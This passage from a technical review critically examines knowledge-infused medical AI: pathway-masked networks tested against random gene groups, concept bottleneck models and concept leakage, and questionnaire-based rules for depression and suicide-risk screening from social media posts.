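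In 12 of the 15 models, neither version was significantly better. In the other three, the version with random groups was significantly better: PathDNN, which predicts how sensitive cancer cells are to drugs; MPVNN, which predicts survival; and DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return. The table shows these three and three of the others, with the standard deviation over runs. The C-index is similar to AUROC but measures how well a model ranks patients by survival time. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains.

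| Model | Score | Real pathways | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | $R^2$ | 0.801 ± 0.007 | 0.806 ± 0.007 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 ± 0.081 | 0.645 ± 0.086 |
| DeepKEGG | AUROC | 0.892 ± 0.088 | 0.897 ± 0.090 |
| Cox-PASNet | C-index | 0.672 ± 0.002 | 0.672 ± 0.002 |
| P-NET | AUROC | 0.899 ± 0.021 | 0.892 ± 0.027 |
| PathGNN | AUROC | 0.693 ± 0.067 | 0.687 ± 0.060 |

The random groups' three wins were small. Their advantage in DeepKEGG came mainly from bladder cancer, where they raised AUROC from 0.951 to 0.973. In the other five cancers, the difference was less than 0.01 in either direction. The runs also reused the same patients in different combinations, which can make a tiny difference look more certain than it is. These results give little reason to prefer random groups, but they count against the idea that real pathways are responsible for the models' accuracy.

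Several details of the study strengthen that conclusion. The researchers used settings chosen for the real pathways in both versions, which should have favoured the real pathways. They repeated the randomisation 30 times for five of the models and found that the original random groups had not performed unusually well by chance. They also removed the most predictive genes in stages, in case a few strong genes were hiding the value of the pathways, and still found no significant difference between the two versions.

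### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Caranzano and colleagues write that random groups performed "equally well", but a non-significant test doesn't establish that, because the experiment may have been too noisy to detect a difference. For PathGNN, the figures in the table give a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.05 for the advantage of real pathways. For P-NET, the interval is about −0.01 to 0.02. Both intervals include a gain as large as GRAM's for heart failure, where the ontology added 0.014 with all the data. These intervals treat the runs as independent, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

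A proper equivalence test would set a margin in advance, such as 0.01, and check whether the data rule out any larger difference. Cox-PASNet would probably pass, since its two versions agree closely and hardly vary between runs, but PathGNN would not. Across all 15 models, the random version had the higher average in seven and the real version in four, while the other four were tied or depended on which links the researchers randomised. A large general benefit from real pathways is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit in particular models remains possible.

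Other studies did find a benefit. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, shuffled P-NET's masks while keeping the same number of connections. They trained 30 networks with real masks and 30 with shuffled ones, and the networks with shuffled masks had a significantly lower AUPRC. Fortelny and Bock also found that accuracy generally fell when they shuffled the connections in their T cell network.

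The two results for P-NET conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues used one fixed division of the data, with 102 test patients, and varied only the random start, so their result shows that the real masks did better on those patients, but not that they would do better on others. Caranzano and colleagues varied the patients, which makes a small advantage harder to detect but is a better test of whether it would hold for other patients. The studies also used different scores, AUPRC and AUROC.

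The method of randomisation also affects the comparison. In the four-gene example, randomisation might assign TP53 and MDM4 to growth signalling, and AR, TP53 and MDM4 to p53 signalling. Both pathways keep their size, as in Caranzano and colleagues' method, but PTEN drops from two pathways to none. With thousands of genes, random assignment mostly evens out the number of pathways per gene, so genes that belonged to many pathways lose some and genes that belonged to few gain some. The original and randomised networks then differ in structure as well as in biological content. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks based on the fly's visual system, warns that keeping only the numbers of nodes and links is usually not enough for such comparisons.

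Pedersen and colleagues report two other results that make it harder to draw biological conclusions from P-NET's accuracy. The network performed about as well when they cut its hidden layers from six to two, so the broader pathways seem to have added little. They also trained a graph neural network on the same patients, using a different source of knowledge about how genes interact. The two models had similar AUPRCs, 0.86 for the graph network and 0.89 for P-NET, but their estimates differed by at least 10% for 50 of the 102 test patients.

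### The genes survive, but the pathway names don't

Caranzano and colleagues also compared the real and random versions' explanations. In DeepKEGG, 21 of the 100 most important features in the real version were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 in the random version. In PINNet, a model for Alzheimer's disease, genes with a known link to the disease had significantly higher importance in both versions. For two other models, the correlations between the real and random versions' rankings were 0.40 and 0.56. The researchers concluded that real pathways offered no clear advantage in interpretability.

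We should expect this at the level of genes, because both versions receive the same measurements of the same genes and differ only in how the genes are grouped. If extra copies of AR are common in resistant tumours and rare in primary ones, a network can learn to use AR whichever group it belongs to. The figures of 21 and 20 also need a baseline, because 100 features chosen at random would also include some related to tumours. Similar totals don't mean that the two lists contain the same features.

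The result doesn't show that explanations in terms of pathways remain meaningful in a random network. There, the unit labelled "p53 signalling" may combine genes that have nothing to do with p53, so its label would be uninformative even if DeepLIFT scored the unit accurately. Caranzano and colleagues left PathCNN, whose explanations identify whole pathways, out of the comparison because its important features would no longer correspond to real pathways in the random version.

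A high score for a real pathway unit can be read as a claim about the model or about the tumour. The claim about the model is that this combination of genes contributed this much to its output. That can be faithful, and equally so for a random group if we list the genes instead of using the label. The claim about the tumour is that the process the unit is named after is disturbed. The mask can't establish this, and if random groups predict just as well, the model's accuracy doesn't support it either.

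Familiar names among the top units are not enough to show that a network's built-in knowledge explains its predictions. Fortelny and Bock found that, before correction for connectivity, their shuffled networks gave high weights to known regulators of T cells about as often as the real network did. A biologist who saw only a shuffled network's list at that stage might well have found it convincing. After correction, the real network was among the best at picking out the known regulators.

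A better test would compare each highly ranked pathway with many random groups of genes of the same size that contain the same leading gene. If "growth signalling" scores no higher than other groups that include AR, the explanation should name AR and leave out the pathway. Researchers could also measure the pathway's activity in the same tumours by another method and check whether the unit's value rises and falls with it.

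## Diagnosing images by way of named clinical concepts

Unlike P-NET, a concept bottleneck trains its units to match their names. People first label images with clinical findings, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and the network learns to score each finding. It then makes its diagnosis from these scores alone.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote the design as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. A neural network $g$ turns the image $x$ into a short list of concept scores, and $f$, often just a weighted sum, turns the scores into a diagnosis $\hat{y}$. The concepts are usually visible findings, but they can also be questionnaire items.

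### A diagnosis from three scores

Suppose a model estimates the chance of pneumonia from three findings on a chest X-ray. One is consolidation, which means fluid or pus has filled part of the lung.

| Finding | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.70 |
| Constant | | | −1.00 |
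| Sum | | | −0.90 |

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the sum $s$ into a probability of 0.29. If a radiologist sees clear consolidation on the X-ray, they can replace the score of 0.2 with 1. The sum rises by 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0, to 1.1, and the probability rises to 0.75. As with the edits in DG-Viz, this change shows how the model behaves, not what is true of the patient.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, predicting the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 by way of ten findings that radiologists had graded. They trained it in three ways:

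- Independent training fits $f$ to the radiologists' own grades.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both functions together, with a setting for how much the concept labels count.

The typical error (root mean square) was 0.42 for the joint and sequential versions, and 0.44 for both the independent version and an ordinary network. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but it did in identifying 200 species of birds, where the three versions got 20% to 24% of photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

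When a program replaced two of the ten knee scores with the radiologists' grades, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when joint training gave the concept labels too little weight, replacing scores made the predictions slightly worse.

### KnoBo and its questions from medical texts

Koh and colleagues needed a radiologist's grades for every training image. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) avoided this need in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. Their method, KnoBo, takes its concepts from medical texts and its labels from existing radiology reports.

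To find the concepts, a program searches 5.5 million PubMed articles for the name of each diagnosis. GPT-4 reads the ten best matches and writes yes-or-no questions about visible findings, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The questions must not name the disease. Each new question becomes another search query, and the process repeats until there are about 200 questions. KnoBo keeps the 150 that its predictors can answer most accurately.

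Each question then gets its own logistic regression, which predicts the answer from features that a vision network has extracted from the image. The training labels come from a smaller language model, Flan-T5, which processes 2,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, and classifies whether each report implies a "yes". Skin images had no such reports, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, generated descriptions of 56,590 of them.

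The last step is a weighted sum, and this is where KnoBo uses medical knowledge a second time. For every diagnosis $y$ and concept $c$, a language model states whether the concept should count for the diagnosis ($s_{y,c} = +1$) or against it ($s_{y,c} = -1$). Training adds a penalty for disagreement:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{N N_C} \sum_{y,c} \left| \tanh(w_{y,c}) - s_{y,c} \right|$$

where $N$ is the number of diagnoses, $N_C$ the number of concepts and $w_{y,c}$ the weight. A weight of 0.5, whose tanh is 0.46, adds 0.54 to the sum if the concept should count for the diagnosis and 1.46 if it should count against it. The scheme has no zero for irrelevant findings, so the penalty pushes every concept to matter for every diagnosis. Removing it lowered KnoBo's overall score by 2.0 points on X-rays but only 0.1 on skin images.

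In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) had a radiologist decide which links their model should have between 11 findings and six diagnostic labels, marking each link as strong, weak or absent. The model with these ratings had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 when the same kind of model learned all the links from data. The ratings also set the links' starting values, so the gain may not come only from ruling out implausible links.

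### Training on one link and testing on its reverse

KnoBo is mainly meant to keep working when the data change. Yang and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, five of X-rays and five of skin images, in which they deliberately linked the diagnosis to something irrelevant. In one, the training images of benign and malignant lesions came from different hospitals, one in Barcelona and one in Vienna, and the test images reversed the link. A model that had learned only to recognise the hospital would get every test image wrong, even though it would be right on every new image with the original link. The other datasets linked the diagnosis to sex, age, race or skin colour, the patient's position, the site of the lesion or the source of the X-ray. The researchers also used ten datasets with ordinary random splits.

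The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The vision transformer is an ordinary network fine-tuned on each dataset. LSL has no bottleneck, but its vision network trains on KnoBo's concept labels and then on the diagnoses. PCBM-h uses KnoBo's concepts and adds a bypass from the image features to the diagnosis. LaBo is a bottleneck model with concepts that GPT-4 proposed without consulting documents.

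| Model | X-ray, link kept | X-ray, link reversed | X-ray, random split | Skin, link kept | Skin, link reversed | Skin, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| LSL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| PCBM-h | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

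The paper's headline gain of 32.4% is KnoBo's average lead, in percentage points, over the vision transformer after the reversal. This lead is large, but LSL came within four points of KnoBo on X-rays without a bottleneck, so much of the robustness there seems to come from training on concept labels. LaBo's poor result also shows that predicting from named concepts isn't enough to make a model robust.

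Guessing would score 50% on these reversed tests, so KnoBo's 58.8% on X-rays is still poor. On the datasets that used age and position, it scored 39% and 45%, worse than guessing. On skin images with a random split, KnoBo was six points behind the vision transformer. A hospital would accept that loss only if it expected a fairly serious shift in its data.

### Did the medical texts matter?

Yang and colleagues built KnoBo's list of questions from four collections of texts, and once from GPT-4 alone. The scores combine results from tests with and without built-in links.

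| Source of the concepts | X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 72.9 | 77.7 |
| Textbooks | 72.4 | 77.9 |
| Wikipedia | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| StatPearls (a medical reference work) | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| PubMed | 73.7 | 78.2 |

PubMed came first on both, but it beat GPT-4 alone by less than a point. On X-rays, the other three collections did slightly worse than no documents. GPT-4 had probably already learned most of what these texts contain about common findings. Two medical students who rated samples of the questions found GPT-4's own about as relevant to diagnosis as those from the documents, at 3.8 to 3.9 out of 4. But each question from the documents comes with the passage that inspired it, so a doctor can check its source.

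### Which part of the explanation is faithful

In the pneumonia example, the table of contributions is a faithful account of how the model got from its scores to 0.29, because it contains every number that the last step used and the contributions add up exactly. GraphCare's importance scores are not guaranteed to be faithful in this way. If $f$ is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, the diagnosis still depends only on the scores, but a clinician can't read off each finding's contribution.

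The table doesn't show where the scores came from. A neural network that gives "enlarged heart" a score of 0.7 may have measured the heart, or it may have picked up something that tends to accompany large hearts, such as signs of old age. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined this problem using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. In bird photographs, the score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. They caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to the task.

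KnoBo's result on age is more direct evidence. Its last step uses only answers to clinical questions, yet reversing the link between age and diagnosis pushed its accuracy below 50%. Those answers must therefore have contained information about age. An explanation that listed lung opacity and an enlarged heart would have described the last step accurately without revealing the influence of age.

### Concept leakage

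A score can thus contain information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no". That answer can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

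The extra accuracy came from the exact values of the scores. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so $g$ might give the 9 a score of 0.03 for "is a 4" and the 0 a score of 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but $f$ can use the difference to tell the digits apart. This happened even though the researchers had trained $g$ before $f$, so $g$'s training did not reward it for helping with the final task.

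Meaningless concepts also produced accurate predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues split the images with random planes through the space of pixel values and treated the side on which an image fell as a concept. With 100 such concepts, the model predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's concepts mean anything. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reached the same conclusion about bottlenecks added to already trained networks, because these bottlenecks only marginally outperformed random projections of the same size.

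Margeloiu and colleagues showed on the knee X-rays that joint training makes leakage worse. They gave each model a single finding from which to predict severity. The typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 with radiologists' grades, depending on the finding, but only 0.44 to 0.50 with jointly trained scores for the same findings. A score that predicts severity much better than the finding itself must contain more than the finding. This makes both the score and its weight misleading to a radiologist, because a large weight on "bone spurs" may reflect other information that the network has encoded in the score.

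### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

Rounding each score to yes or no before the last step reduces leakage but doesn't always remove it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But with Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 random concepts, the true yes-or-no labels alone gave 78% accuracy, because enough labels together can still describe an image. In their tests, adding an unlabelled unit to absorb the extra information also failed, as did removing correlations between concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues favour independent training, in which $f$ never learns from the network's own scores.

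Other researchers try to measure leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information that the scores $\hat{c}$ give about the diagnosis $y$ once we know the yes-or-no concepts $c$. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the diagnosis, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. But a low leakage score doesn't show that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model showed almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image and hardly used its concepts.

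Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. It would be better to let the extra information through, keep it separate from the scores that people can edit, and train the model to predict well when all its concepts are correct. On bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73% accuracy, compared with 48% for one without leakage. The two models shared about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species, roughly as many as two leak-free models with different random starts.

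This argument is strong on accuracy and the ability to correct concepts, but weaker on explanation. The 500 unlabelled units presumably account for most of the 25 extra points, but a list of the top five concepts would leave them out, because each unit can have a small weight even when their combined effect is large. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, but a leak-free model's concepts do include everything its last step used, even if they omit much about the disease. In medicine, the unnamed information could also be the hospital or the patient's age. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

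### Does correcting the scores help?

Correcting a wrong score can make a diagnosis worse. Suppose that a patient without pneumonia has none of the three findings from the earlier example, but the model scores consolidation at 0.8 and an enlarged heart at 1.0. The two errors partly cancel, and the predicted probability of pneumonia is 0.50. If a radiologist corrects only the heart score, the probability rises to 0.73. Correcting both scores lowers it to 0.27.

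Gains from correcting scores vary widely in simulated tests. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing every wrong score raised the area under the curve by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The test assumed that somebody already knew which scores were wrong. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that corrections don't consistently help on images from a different source than the training data.

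Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, warn against judging a model only by how rarely corrections do harm. They split the effect of corrections into average harm and average useful gain. If one model has a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.20, corrections reduce its error by 0.15. Another with a harm of 0.01 and a gain of 0.08 looks safer, but its error falls by only 0.07. They found this pattern in breast ultrasound when comparing two training methods from the same starting predictions. Training against the worst-case correction reduced harm, but it reduced useful gain by more in all 21 comparisons.

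### NeRD and the number of concepts to check

Corrections also take time. A bottleneck for skin lesions may have about 30 concepts, and a dermatologist can't check them all for every patient. *NeRD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from KnoBo's) reduced the list to about six per image.

NeRD first learns logical rules that combine pairs of concepts, such as "A and not B", and assigns each rule to a diagnosis. For each training image, it takes the rules that the image satisfies and that belong to the correct diagnosis. It merges them and removes redundant findings, such as the absence of an atypical pigment network when the image has a typical one. A template turns the remaining findings into a short text that ends with the diagnosis. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts images, to write such texts for new patients.

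They tested it on two public sets of skin images, separating melanoma from other lesions in Derm7pt and malignant from benign conditions in Fitzpatrick17k.

| Model | Derm7pt accuracy | Fitzpatrick17k accuracy | Concepts per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (InceptionV3) | 81.8% | 88.0% | none |
| Sequential concept bottleneck | 79.0% | 76.9% | 28 and 32 |
| NeRD | 80.8% | 88.7% | 6 and 6 |

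Derm7pt has only 395 test images, so NeRD's lead over the bottleneck amounts to seven patients. On Fitzpatrick17k, where the sequential bottleneck did unusually badly, a jointly trained one reached 88.4%. So NeRD roughly matched its rivals' accuracy with far fewer concepts, but 23% of the findings it produced on Derm7pt were wrong.

In a blinded study, dermatology-trained experts read texts without seeing the images and judged how likely each lesion was to be malignant. Three experts took part for Derm7pt and two for Fitzpatrick17k, with eight cases each. A confident correct answer scored 2 and a confident wrong one −2. NeRD's texts averaged 1.17 on Derm7pt and 0.94 on Fitzpatrick17k, compared with 0.67 and 0.81 for texts that listed every concept. Each method received only 16 ratings on Fitzpatrick17k, so the totals there were 15 and 13 points. The texts came from training cases, so NeRD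 had chosen their findings from human annotations with the correct diagnosis available. The study supports NeRD's way of choosing findings, but it didn't test the explanations the model writes for new patients.

The researchers also corrected wrong findings in Derm7pt cases that the model had misdiagnosed. An average of 2.3 corrections per case fixed 20 of 73 diagnoses and raised overall accuracy to 85.8%. The sequential bottleneck needed 6.6 corrections per case to fix 16 of 82. Although the paper calls this an expert-in-the-loop study, the corrections came from the dataset's annotations, not from clinicians at work. Because the researchers edited only misdiagnosed cases, no correction could make a right diagnosis wrong.

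Unlike a bottleneck, NeRD's language model receives the whole image, so its diagnosis can depend on features that its shorter explanations omit. The 20 repaired diagnoses show that the text has some influence. The other 53 stayed wrong, either because the corrected findings were not enough for a diagnosis or because the model relied on the image instead. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by pairing each text with another patient's image and counting how often the diagnosis changes.

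## Using questionnaires and clinical rules as part of the model

A concept bottleneck restricts a diagnosis to named findings, but it usually learns from data how to combine them. Clinicians often have a written procedure for combining findings. For example, they may screen for depression by adding up the answers to the nine questions of the PHQ-9. In *Process Knowledge-Infused AI*, Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2022) call such a procedure process knowledge, an ordered set of information that follows clinical guidelines or experts' own categories. A knowledge graph can link insomnia to depression, but it doesn't specify which question to ask next. A procedure can be a flow chart, which is how the paper describes the C-SSRS scale for suicide risk, or a flat list, like the GAD-7 questionnaire for anxiety.

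A written rule can determine the model's final decision, supply a formula whose weights the model learns, discourage certain outputs during training, or account for all the reasoning.

### From a text to a list of symptoms

In process knowledge-infused learning (PKiL), the rule makes the final decision. The method of Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023), in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, starts with a language model fine-tuned on social media posts about mental health. The model turns a post $x$ and each questionnaire item $C_j$ into embeddings. The answer to an item is "yes" if the similarity $S$ between the two embeddings reaches a threshold for that item:

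$$C_j(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad S(e_x, e_{C_j}) \geq \theta_j$$

Suppose that an invented person writes about no longer enjoying anything and waking at four most nights. For three of the nine PHQ-9 items, the program might compute:

| PHQ-9 item | Similarity | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 0.71 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much | 0.66 | 0.55 | Yes |
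| Poor appetite or overeating | 0.28 | 0.50 | No |

The written rule then produces the label "depression" because at least one answer is "yes".

After fine-tuning, only the thresholds remain to be learned, nine for the PHQ-9 and six for the C-SSRS. Roy and colleagues choose the values that give the fewest errors on labelled posts, either by trying values in small steps or with Newton's method, which uses the slope of the error. With hard thresholds, the error changes only in jumps and has no useful slope, so trying values is the more natural choice, although they describe the problem as strongly convex, meaning it has a single best solution that is easy to find.

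The clinician sees the post divided into passages of up to three sentences, each marked with the items it matched. The program also marks a passage as positive if its similarity to an item is low enough, although irrelevant passages, such as a remark about the weather, would also have low similarity to every symptom.

The printed rule is much looser than the PHQ-9 itself. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of patients at US sleep centres, describes the usual scoring. Each item scores 0 to 3 for how often the symptom occurred in the past two weeks, and a total of 10 or more is the common threshold for a possible major depressive episode. Our invented person's two symptoms would score at most 6. Under PKiL's rule, bad sleep alone is enough for "depression", so the label means only that the text seems to mention at least one symptom.

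This rule also makes no use of order, which matters more when a program asks the questions. *ProKnow* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2023) describes such a program for depression and anxiety. Psychiatrists approved follow-up questions for each questionnaire item and ranked them, so that a question about frequency comes before one about causes. The program scores each possible next question by its probability under a language model, its place in the ranking and its match with two collections of mental health terms. The paper reports 89% safer questions and a 96% reduction in ordering errors. But it defines safety as a match with one of those collections, so both results mostly show that the program followed its instructions. The two lists in the printed sample of safety terms also appear to be swapped, since "terrified" is under depression and "low spirit" is under anxiety.

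### Accuracy and the experts' ratings

In the first version of PKiL, the rule was a decision tree based on the C-SSRS. *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2022) tested it on posts by 448 Reddit users. The baseline in each row predicts the label directly from the same embeddings. Scores are accuracy and AUROC, both multiplied by 100.

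| Language model | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, PKiL with cosine similarity | Accuracy, PKiL with Gaussian similarity | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, PKiL with cosine similarity | AUROC, PKiL with Gaussian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 75 | 83 | 84 | 69 | 78 | 72 |
| XLNet | 70 | 80 | 84 | 65 | 69 | 71 |
| RoBERTa | 67 | 70 | 71 | 62 | 64 | 62 |
| T5 | 67 | 72 | 75 | 54 | 52 | 64 |
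| ERNIE | 68 | 75 | 80 | 62 | 69 | 71 |
| Longformer | 50 | 65 | 67 | 38 | 49 | 48 |

PKiL improved accuracy in every row, but AUROC rose less consistently, and Longformer's AUROC stayed below 50, the value expected from guessing. A few thresholds are easier to learn from 448 users than a full classifier, so some of the gain may come from the model's simplicity rather than the questions. Replacing the C-SSRS items with unrelated sentences would help separate the two effects.

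The 2023 version used two datasets, PRIMATE and CSSRS 2.0. PRIMATE has depression-related posts that people labelled for each PHQ-9 symptom. For CSSRS 2.0, a program first labelled 448 posts using the written rule and a fixed similarity threshold of 0.5. Three experts then reviewed the labels and changed 235 of them, and those 235 posts became the dataset. The experts therefore judged the method without trained thresholds to be wrong on more than half of the posts. Roy and colleagues report that the method with trained thresholds improved on the baselines by up to 14% on CSSRS 2.0 and 23% on PRIMATE.

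Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI language model that answered each item as a question, did best on CSSRS 2.0 and had the highest accuracy on PRIMATE. This makes sense because a text that denies a symptom can closely resemble the item describing it, and a language model can recognize the denial. However, how the model reaches each answer is harder to inspect than a similarity score.

*Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (2024) reports that a mental health professional relabelled PRIMATE posts for loss of interest or pleasure and found a considerable number of false positives in the original labels. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o instead marked the passages that corresponded to PHQ-9 symptoms, and three clinicians selected the outputs they agreed with. The clinicians' agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect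 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Roy and colleagues asked the experts who had helped to build CSSRS 2.0 how often they found the models' explanations beneficial. The experts found PKiL's explanations beneficial 70% of the time, compared with 47% for the baselines, which highlighted words according to their attention weights. But the experts had been told that humans wrote PKiL's explanations and that language models produced the others. The researchers describe this as a control for bias, yet it could easily have favoured PKiL. The ratings also measure only whether the experts found the explanations useful, not whether the explanations are faithful.

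### A suicide-risk rule that doesn't match the scale

The rule printed in the 2023 paper uses six conditions from the C-SSRS:

1. A wish to be dead
2. Non-specific active suicidal thoughts
3. Thoughts that include a method, without intent to act
4. Some intent to act, without a specific plan
5. A specific plan and intent
6. An aborted or self-interrupted attempt

The label is "attempt" if all six are true, "behaviour" if the first five are true, "ideation" if the first two are true and "indication" if only the first is true.

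According to the review *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, the C-SSRS, by contrast, was designed to distinguish suicidal thoughts from suicidal behaviour, and it measures them in separate sections. The first five of the six conditions above all concern thoughts, yet together they produce the label "behaviour". None of the six covers an actual attempt, which the C-SSRS lists separately from aborted and interrupted ones.

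The requirement for all six is also nearly impossible to meet. As worded in *Psychometric validation of the Columbia-Suicide Severity rating scale in Spanish-speaking adolescents*, item 3 specifies no intent, item 4 specifies some intent but no specific plan, and item 5 specifies both intent and a specific plan. If the items are read literally, no two of them can be true of a person at the same moment. PKiL can still output "yes" for all three, probably because their wording is so similar that a text close to one tends to be close to the others.

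The screening version takes the highest item answered "yes" and doesn't require the lower ones. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, a Korean validation study, gives this as a severity score from 0 to 5 and places people who score 4 or more in the high-risk group. The two PKiL papers differ from this and from each other:

| Items answered "yes" | 2022 tree | 2023 rule | Screening version |
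|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | Ideation | Indication | Severity 1 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Behaviour or attempt | Ideation | Severity 4, high risk |

Suppose the answers for a patient are "yes" to items 1, 2 and 6, and "no" to the rest. The 2023 rule would give "ideation", although the patient has reported an aborted attempt. The explanation would list the three "yes" answers and the resulting label. It would describe the final step faithfully, because the program did apply this rule to these answers. But a clinician who relied on the label would miss the behaviour that the scale is meant to identify.

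Readers can't detect this problem from PKiL's accuracy scores, because the experts corrected the labels by referring to the same conditions, so a model can agree with the labels and still misapply the C-SSRS. But the mistake is visible in the written rule, and a few lines would correct it by reporting the highest level of ideation and recording behaviour separately.

### Rules with weights that the model learns

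A clinical rule such as "high glucose and high body mass index" has sharp edges, and its thresholds may not suit every population. A logical neural network keeps the rule's structure but learns its weights and thresholds from data. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used one to predict diabetes. They replaced the logical "and" of two conditions, $x$ and $y$, with

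$$\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \beta - w_1(1-x) - w_2(1-y))\big)$$

where $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1 and training sets $\beta$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If all three are 1, then $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.4$ give 1 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.3. If $w_2$ falls to 0.5, a weak second condition matters less and the result rises to 0.6. The network builds "or" from the same formula, and constraints on the weights keep both operators close to ordinary logic.

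Lu and colleagues wrote five rules and trained them on the Pima dataset, which has eight measurements for each of 768 women, about a third of whom had diabetes. The rule with the best F1 score predicts diabetes from either family history and age, or a combination of glucose, insulin, body mass index, skin thickness, blood pressure and number of pregnancies.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
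| Logistic regression | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.826 |
| Random forest | 0.770 | 0.588 | 0.834 |
| Rule: glucose and body mass index | 0.734 | 0.364 | 0.804 |
| Rule: family history, insulin and age | 0.649 | 0.036 | 0.651 |
| Rule: two pathways, all eight measurements | 0.805 | 0.600 | 0.846 |

The best rule's lead over the random forest is equivalent to only five or six of the 154 test patients. The two may also have been tested differently. The rules' accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of patients out of 154, while the baselines' correspond to whole numbers out of 768. This suggests that the researchers tested the rules on a single split and the baselines by cross-validation on the whole dataset. The choice of rule also mattered far more than the choice between rules and other methods, since a rule requiring family history, insulin and age together found only two of the 55 test patients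 with diabetes.

The diagram of a trained rule is faithful because it describes the model completely, but readers can easily mistake the threshold $\theta$ for a cut-off. The network multiplies the measurement $f$ by a smooth function, $\sigma(f - \theta)$. With a threshold of 0.6, measurements of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 become about 0.24, 0.30 and 0.37, without a jump at 0.6.

The learned thresholds also depend on the rest of the rule. Some glucose thresholds were below the dataset's median of 117. Lu and colleagues suggest that these low thresholds compensate for requiring many conditions at once. This is more convincing than their other interpretation, that even modest elevations matter, because a value below the median is hardly an elevation. Doctors should therefore not take the learned threshold as a clinical cut-off for glucose. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one disease in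 a small group, and that rules written by experts can introduce bias.

### Penalising drugs that interact

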